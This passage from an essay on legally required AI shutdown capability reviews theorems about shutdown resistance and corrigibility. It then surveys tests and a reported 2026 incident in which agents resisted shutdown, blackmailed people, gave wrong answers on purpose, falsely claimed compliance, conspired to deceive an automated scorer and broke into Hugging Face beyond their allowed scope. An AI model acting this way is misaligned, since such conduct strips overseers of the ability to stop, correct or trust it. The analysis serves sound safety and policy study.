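2. A sufficiently capable system can represent this fact and can interfere with its own shutdown.
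3. Such a system will therefore tend to resist a shutdown, unless something in its design prevents this.
4. By the time a system can resist, it may be too late to add a reliable way of stopping it.

It follows that developers should secure the ability to stop a system before it becomes capable of resisting. Making this a legal duty requires the further premise that developers will not do enough unless they are required to. The argument from malfunction also relies on this premise.

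The second step excludes most software. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Like other chess programs, MuZero cannot represent or prevent its own shutdown, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it.

### Why almost any goal might favour staying on

The first step comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot indifferent to its own survival must avoid destruction if destruction would prevent it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, known as instrumental convergence, certain means, including survival, acquiring resources and keeping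 one's goals unchanged, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom conflates the claim that something is valuable to have with the claim that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. Similarly, a system might benefit from staying on but lose more by fighting a shutdown than by accepting it.

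Gallow then uses decision theory to examine what a superintelligent agent would pursue if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. Rationality alone turns out to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that leave more options open later. It does not favour survival, since some possible desires make staying on useful and others make it pointless or unwelcome. (The preference for keeping present desires bears on correction more than on shutdown, and Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires it.)

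The result depends on the assumption of random desires, which Gallow grants Bostrom for the sake of argument. Developers train systems for tasks, and most tasks remain unfinished if the system stops halfway. In one of Gallow's own examples, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources or new technology, but it has to keep running until it delivers the milk. The criticism therefore works better against sweeping predictions about superintelligence than against the modest claim that a system with a job to do has a reason to stay on. Gallow is still right that resisting shutdown may not be worth the time it takes. If disabling the switch would take an hour and a shutdown is unlikely, the milk agent does better to leave for the shop.

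Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different difficulty. A system may have several goals, and staying on may serve one while conflicting with another, such as respecting the wishes of the person asking it to stop. Predicting whether the system will resist then requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many goals, which gives many systems a reason not to cause one. But a shutdown law can be worthwhile for preventing much smaller harms. SB 1047 counted $500 million of damage as critical, and a system could do that much harm without frustrating any of its own goals.

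Some researchers have tried to show that resistance is likely even if nobody knows the system's goals. Thorstad describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about a system in a situation unlike any in its training. Many reward functions, which score each state of the world, fit the training equally well, and Krakovna and Kramar treat them as equally likely. Any function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the score for being off with the score for a state the system can keep returning to, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. A situation can contain many such states, so the functions that favour staying on can greatly outnumber the rest.

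Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal needs no separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and current models also carry much of what they learn into new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour reveals little about what the agent will do. These objections seem right, because the counting arguments show only that training need not exclude resistance, which is much weaker than showing that resistance is likely.

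### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences instead. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause a button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Suppose that the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent the pressing and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. The theorem is that an agent which prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent which prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to cause it. Tampering costs nothing in this setting,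 and the proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each action.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes it considers equally good.
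- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

With these in place, the result is not surprising, because preventing the press shifts 40 percentage points of probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more.

The second theorem implies that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on what other options are available, and are complete, which means that the agent either ranks any two options or finds them exactly equal. If such an agent has no preference between A and B, and prefers C to A, it must also prefer C to B. Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It may have a short run or a long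 one, and discover between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer that short run to a long run with three facts, and prefer a long run with five facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore be exactly equal to at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, and so has a preference about the button.

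Tampering usually takes time or computing power, but the third theorem shows that this may not deter a patient agent. The theorem assumes independence from other options, transitivity and completeness. It also assumes that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step, that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown, and that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Such an agent will in some cases make a sacrifice to prevent or cause a shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between stopping after the first step and running for another step without discovering anything. It will then give up the 50 facts if this prevents a shutdown before the second step.

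The theorems do not establish that any actual system meets these conditions. They are more useful as a list of conditions that a designer might try to change. Thornley finds none that a developer could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that would keep it shutdownable. The obvious one to try is indifference to tampering, since a developer could penalise the agent whenever it blocks the button. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that its trainers thought of. It could still hide its behaviour, build a decoy button, mislead the person about to press the real one, or create versions of itself that do not respond to it. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

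Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can also change an AI agent's preference, both because it is evidence that carrying on will end badly and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will see disobedience as a drawback. This is a good reply for agents that do care about people's wishes, but Thornley's concern is that developers cannot yet confirm that an agent does. The two therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how far to trust training.

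Another option is to give up completeness. An agent could have preferences among runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, and so have no reason to prolong its own operation. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the game. The agents collected almost as many coins as possible in the time they had, and chose between game lengths more or less at random. The drawback is that they would choose at random even if a longer game offered a thousand more coins, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to sell an agent that often stops early when nobody wants it to.

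### Learners that ignore interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without foreseeing anything. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting them, and the robot learns to stay indoors. If it could reach the shutdown button, it might learn to disable the button instead.

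Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, outside the task, and use a learning method that disregards it. Q-learning, a standard method, already does this. It estimates the value of an action as if the robot will choose the best available action next, even if an interruption made it do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses whatever action actually came next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change to the method corrects this. The robot then learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a comparable result for an idealised learner that no real computer could run, and present it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

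These proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that never entirely stops experimenting. They also require some randomness in whether an interruption takes effect, though that randomness can shrink towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. Developers mostly use these methods for reinforcement learning on language models. A language model can also learn about shutdown from its training text before anyone interrupts it.

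One disadvantage of disregarding interruptions is that the robot does not prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot due to shut down at 2 a.m. every day should put its work in order first, and that this may need a completely different solution. The bakery agent with a message queued for noon would have the same problem.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues ask when a machine would have a reason of its own to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain what would do so.

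Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows the value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, which gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

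The advantage disappears as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. In the last column below, the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching itself off | Deferring, human never errs | Deferring, human errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
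| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and loses by deferring to one who makes mistakes. At 95 per cent certainty, deferring to a human who errs one time in ten is already slightly worse than acting alone, so the robot would bypass its switch. The uncertain robot in the first row tolerates far more error. If the human errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above zero until *e* reaches about 43 per cent. Beyond that point, the robot would switch itself off rather than act, because it expects the action to do more harm than good.

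Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

*σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*,

where *r* measures how closely the human's choice tracks the action's value and *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Sometimes a low value is appropriate. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a car that was wrongly confident of its own driving would treat an adult in the same way. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of its user's wishes to be much help, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a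 fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

All this assumes that the robot already aims to benefit the human. If it has some other goal, the human's decision to switch it off gives the robot no information about how to achieve that goal. The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The machine they describe is worth trying to build, but their result gives little reassurance about machines built differently.

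### Two recent proposals

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to explicit shutdown instructions. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and 10 for each task it finishes. With eleven tasks left, it scores 110 by ignoring the instruction and 100 by obeying. A larger reward for obedience only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite reward would make every obedient option equally good, so the machine would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

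The proposed solution is to rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The machine compares two options by obedience first and by tasks only to break a tie, so no number of tasks can outweigh an instruction to stop. ("Non-Archimedean" refers to this property.) When the instruction is to continue, staying on ranks first, so the machine does not shut itself down to avoid its work.

The proposal assumes a machine that maximises expected utility, a shutdown preference that is independent of the task, and a person who gives the shutdown instruction without error. It must also be safe for the machine to stop, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine would have difficulty learning this preference from examples of people's choices, so they suggest building it in and letting the machine learn only the value of the tasks. That suits a program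 with an explicit scoring rule better than a language model, whose weights nobody sets by hand. The proof also assumes that the person gives the instruction, so it does not cover a machine that persuades its user not to give one and can then finish its tasks without disobeying.

They also point out that, in current training, developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers even when those people cannot compare them. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next day and so look unreliable. The off-switch game implies that a machine that learns from such choices has less reason to defer to people.

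*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of making shutdown the system's primary goal, which Goldstein and Robinson, among others, had explored before. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a button just outside it that shuts the system down. A system that cannot reach the button pursues its secondary goal, which is to do useful work. If it acquires a dangerous ability, it can use that ability to escape the inner sandbox, and it then presses the button. For example, the developer could set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox when the system visits it, so a system that gained unrestricted internet access could immediately shut itself down.

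Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things are true:

- A system at the lower level can get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system between the two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system will leave the inner sandbox at once and press the button.
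- Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer admits that these assumptions are strong. The third could fail if earlier training to complete every task led the system to finish its secondary goal first. The last depends on people, and a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop. Users might also come to depend on a system that works for years before it escapes the inner sandbox. Still, a developer can combine the scheme with other safeguards, and the scheme might detect a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

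### Corrigibility and halting capability

These proposals aim at corrigibility, a property of the AI system itself. As Thorstad reports, Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures (such as a shutdown button) if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Halting capability, by contrast, is a property of the developer's arrangements, such as its servers, access keys, staff and procedures.

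A developer's ability to halt a model and the model's corrigibility can exist separately. DeepMind can stop MuZero, which is not corrigible in any interesting sense. A perfectly corrigible model would stop if its developer told it to, but a developer that had published the weights could not send that instruction to copies running on other people's computers. The two become connected once a system can interfere with its own controls. As Thornley observes, whether the system shuts down then depends partly on its goals, so a developer with an incorrigible system may lose the ability to halt it.

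SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act require halting capability but not corrigibility. A legislature could easily write that no model may resist its developer, but it would be hard to tell whether a developer had complied. An inspector can time a shutdown, but corrigibility also concerns what the system would do in situations that nobody has staged. According to Thornley, no one understands AI systems well enough to distinguish a general aversion to tampering from a collection of specific ones. A developer could therefore break the law without knowing it. Requiring proof of corrigibility before release would amount to a ban on the most capable agents, since nobody knows how to prove it. Some people would welcome such a ban, but a legislature that wants one should enact it openly.

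The law would also have to specify whom the system must obey, because a model that accepted correction from everybody would accept it from a thief. Orseau and Armstrong want their robot to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time.

A law can more sensibly regulate what developers do about corrigibility. It could require them to test whether a model interferes with a shutdown, report the results and withhold a model that fails, all of which an inspector could check. Perez finds that existing laws seldom specify how to handle resistance or evasion, and that engineers have made real progress on the problem but have not reached a robust solution. Perez therefore proposes a second layer of legal safeguards for when a shutdown fails.

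### The more necessary switch is the less reliable one

If the argument from resistance is right, the systems that people most need to be able to stop are also the ones most likely to defeat a shutdown switch. The argument from malfunction doesn't have this problem, because a worse fault in Knight's router would not have made the router harder to unplug. Conitzer points out that resistance could cause any plan to test a system for dangerous abilities and shut it down if it has them to fail, because the system may be able to prevent the shutdown by the time the test reveals the danger.

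The argument still supports a shutdown requirement even if a system could eventually defeat its switch. There may be a period when the system is dangerous but cannot yet do so, and halting it then could prevent the later danger. The argument therefore supports halting early, on weaker evidence than would justify shutting down an ordinary product. It also supports a duty that starts before training, as SB 1047's did, over one that depends on revenue, as the AI Kill Switch Act's does. It is also a reason for developers to trust old tests less, because a switch that stopped last year's model may not stop a more capable one.

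## What tests and incidents show about resistance to shutdown

Some AI models interfere with attempts to stop them, at least in tests. They do so mainly when stopping would leave a task unfinished, and how often they do so varies greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions. In the largest incident outside a laboratory, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke the rules of a test to get a better score, but there is little sign that they were trying to avoid being shut down.

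### An unfinished set of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, ran the best-known experiment. They gave a language model a series of maths problems on a computer it could operate by typing commands. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. If it went ahead, it would not finish the series unless it first tampered with the script that carried out the shutdown.

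Their results, first reported in 2025 and revised in January 2026, cover more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) notes that some models interfered at rates of up to 97 per cent, even when explicitly instructed not to. Models interfered more often when the instruction to allow the shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A developer would expect the opposite, since standing instructions are supposed to carry more weight.

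In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment to find out why this happens. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
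| Statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

The figures in the first two rows overstate resistance to shutdown, because the researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure. Many of the failures in the first row were attempts to save the work or hand it in early. Some runs in the second row did include attempts to disable or rename the script. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, its printed reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, the reasoning also raised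 the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Google DeepMind concludes that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear guidance on which came first. It therefore treats the behaviour as a risk of accidents, and says the experiment is too noisy to show whether a model also has a mild preference for survival. The point about survival seems right, but "ambiguity" overstates how unclear the instructions were in the second condition, where the user had told the model to comply. A perfect score of zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, and the researchers expect that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

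In a follow-up published while the DeepMind team was preparing its own results, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced interference without eliminating it. The DeepMind researchers then tried Palisade's wording in their own setup and found that it worked less well than theirs, so part of the disagreement stems from differences in prompt wording. Palisade also found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage in the models that already engaged in it. Still, the two teams' findings are closer than the dispute suggests. Palisade's revised paper is titled *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and in DeepMind's last condition resistance disappeared once the task was complete, which supports that title.

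### Office crises and ordinary pressures

In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies, where a model handling email might discover a plan to replace it. Some models responded with blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Rules against such conduct in the system prompt reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that the models' harmful acts in these scenarios are weak evidence of self-preservation. The scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so a model that simply looked for a solution would find the harmful one. Some models also gave the company's interests, not their own survival, as their reason. The scenarios were also artificial, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1 per cent of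 the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If that pattern holds more widely, tests that models recognise as tests may make them look safer than they are.

In *The Shadow Self*, published in January 2026, Chen, Su and colleagues removed the forced choice. They used a language model to write 1,396 workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful and the agent always has a safe way to resolve the problem. In one, a hospital is overwhelmed, a nurse is waiting for summaries of patient records, and the agent could speed things up by sending the records to an outside server. Another model judged whether each of 21 agents did something harmful, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. People who checked a sample of 60 runs agreed with its judgements 95 per cent of the time.

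The agents took a harmful action in 20.9 per cent of runs on average. The rate was 15.8 per cent when they faced a threat of shutdown or restriction, and 26 per cent when they had a chance to save effort. The 15.8 per cent covers any harmful action under such a threat, so a run in which an agent leaked a file and then shut down without resisting would count. It is therefore not the rate at which agents refused to shut down.

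Blackmail, common in the Anthropic study, occurred in only 0.3 per cent of these scenarios. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers now train models specifically against such plainly illegal conduct, and have given shutdown similar attention. These scenarios also did not force a choice, which probably explains some of the difference. A rate from one study is weak evidence of how often a model would behave the same way in another setting.

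### Current models in November 2026

Most of the models in those studies are now old. The largest recent test, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models from six developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person reports a problem that involves the agent. The agent discovers that solving the problem would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained, and the person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital's pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, knowing that the report will get it switched off.

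In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, the agents showed what Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation, which covers any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the change, whatever the reason. In 70 per cent of those cases, or just over 18 per cent of all runs, the necessary step never happened. Rates of self-preservation varied widely even between models from the same developer. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 64 per cent, while Claude Haiku 5.5's was 61 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's was among the lowest. Some newer models therefore rarely resist, but newer models as a group have not stopped resisting.

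The headline figure includes some behaviour that most people would find harmless, such as protesting once and then complying, or handing the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43 per cent of its cases, and many real users would be glad of that. The simulated person never replied after handing over the decision, so an agent that would have given way when asked a second time had no chance to. Still, half of the cases received the highest severity score, for refusing or defeating the change.

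Agents blocked the change in 24 per cent of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12 per cent when the researchers replaced deletion with a restricted mode. Resistance also depended on who had to act. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it often agreed and then did nothing, and 82 per cent of its self-preserving runs blocked the outcome. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent intervened, agents objected slightly more often but prevented it in fewer than half of those cases. How an agent responds when asked to switch itself off is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if someone else switched it off.

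The agents' messages were also a poor guide to their actions. In 35 per cent of the self-preserving runs, an agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Someone reading only the conversation would have counted many of these runs as compliance. Awareness of being tested does not seem to explain the results, since telling agents that they were in an evaluation only reduced the rate from 68 to 60 per cent.

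### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran, without the usual safeguards, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

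The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of them had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be broken into in the required way. From 8 July 2026, some of these agents found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.)

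Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they divided up the work of deceiving it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked, and by 11 July they were running their own commands on its servers. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

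The activity came to an end in stages:

- On 27 June, during an earlier run, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the internal service. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it, took it offline and restarted the tests on 7 July with a fresh copy.
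- Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Some outside process probably killed them, but nobody seems to have been trying to halt the attack.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents without knowing whose they were. It disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.
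- On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI led staff to ExploitGym again. On 20 July they found evidence linking their agents to the break-in, and they stopped the tests.
- By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since found.

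OpenAI traced the intruders to its own tests a week after the lockout, and took nine more days to stop the last version of the model. In its August technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The most telling moment is probably 27 June, when the company chose to let a run continue even though it had linked the suspicious activity to that run and could have stopped it. At that point, the activity looked like a minor security problem to staff, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

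### A test score or resistance to shutdown

There is strong evidence that the agents were after the test score. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many showing both. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the sample also showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified passages, which seem to have been trials of the method. Wherever the investigators saw a reason for the falsification, it was to fool the automated scorer and not a person.

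The agents also gave up their runs rather freely. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably end the volunteer's run or ruin its task. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and it did. Another agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours, then apparently went through with it under pressure from the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents treated this as an outage and waited. Systems with a strong drive to keep running would presumably have behaved differently, although many volunteers had little time left or thought they had already failed.

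Yet the agents did make the activity harder to stop, which is resistance in the behavioural sense. They frequently worked around automated security checks at both companies. Agents whose time was running out passed their notes to others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Ending even hundreds of runs did not end the project, because its results remained where the next agent could find them. The agents did not need to care about their own survival to do any of this, and a person trying to halt the activity would have faced much the same difficulty either way.

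The break-in is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The instructions specified the permitted method, and the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". A few agents limited what they did on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, but most of the agents that raised such concerns carried on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

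These findings have limits. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not run the research model themselves. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they caught it making errors. Most importantly, nobody was trying to stop the agents for most of the incident, so it is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a direct attempt.

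### Survival, unfinished work or misread instructions

If models had a drive to survive, they should resist shutdown even when they had nothing left to do, and more strongly when it was permanent. Some results fit this pattern. In *SurvAIval*, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, against 5 per cent when it would not. The effect of replacing deletion with a restricted mode also fits. The change sharply reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate but had no effect on those in which they cited the task.

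Other results fit badly with the idea that models resist shutdown because of a drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs when the instructions were clear, even though it had been told that it would be wiped. In one pair of scenarios from Zhang and colleagues, agents objected to, delayed or blocked a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent) as when it would remove the agent itself (51 per cent). In April, Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

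Even if current models mostly lack such a drive, a later one could acquire it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single exchanges in which a model argues for its own continuation. The behaviour carried over to 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. It was strongest when the training text gave the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing. In the one run described in detail, the model argued for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Training can therefore make a model inclined to plead, but the experiment does not establish whether the same training would lead an agent with tools to sabotage a shutdown switch.

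Task completion explains more, including the difference between a shutdown halfway through the maths problems and one after them, and most of what the agents did in July. It also explains why, in *SurvAIval*, a coding agent that was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else. Many people would also hesitate to delete those notes, and an engineer might be grateful for the delay. But an engineer who had already considered the notes and still needed the agent to stop would face the same resistance.

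Misread instructions probably account for many of the remaining cases, especially those in which a person gave the agent two conflicting jobs or left a decision to it. Better wording takes little effort and clearly helps, but it did not remove the problem in Palisade's trials, and a prompt can settle only the conflicts its writer foresaw. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour prevented some harmful actions by GPT-4.1 but apparently caused others, and the overall rate fell only from 20 to 17 per cent.

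Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about how much separates these readings. One critic objected that the results with clearer instructions showed only that the model gave the instructions more weight than any reason it had to avoid shutdown. On this view, a model that works out that it must stay on to finish a task is already following the reasoning behind the worry about self-preservation, and longer training on long tasks will strengthen that reasoning. A member of the DeepMind team replied that resisting shutdown because it would prevent a specific assigned task is different from resisting because training has made the model seek to preserve itself in general. The experiment supports the first explanation and offers no real evidence of the second.

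The reply is correct about the evidence, and the distinction matters for predicting what far more capable systems will do, but it matters much less for a halting requirement. In an emergency, people usually need to stop a system while it is still sending the files, making the trades or attacking the network, when the unfinished task gives it a reason to carry on. A developer who tests the switch only on an idle model, or on one that has just handed in its answers, would learn almost nothing about whether the model will stop in the middle of a task.

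Legislators should therefore give the most weight to the task-completion reading, which has the best support. They can require developers to be able to shut models down without proof that any model wants to live. The requirement would still be needed if all the resistance came from misread instructions, because the person ordering the halt may be dealing with the same instructions that went wrong. The evidence leaves the size of the problem uncertain. Rates ranged from 4 to 64 per cent among models tested on the same scenarios in the same month, so a developer has to measure its own model, and measure it again when the model changes.

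## How the two arguments call for different designs

Engineers have a standard measure of how reliable emergency shutdowns are in refineries and chemical plants. It works well for a machine that malfunctions. If the system might resist being stopped, the shutdown is much less reliable by the same measure, which also shows why adding a second switch, the usual remedy, helps so little.

### Probability of failure on demand

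The measure, probability of failure on demand, comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with devices meant to act when something else goes wrong. For a refinery shutdown valve, which may sit unused for years, it is the chance that the valve fails to close when needed. The field's main international standard, IEC 61508, sets four levels of reliability for devices that seldom have to act. The lowest covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

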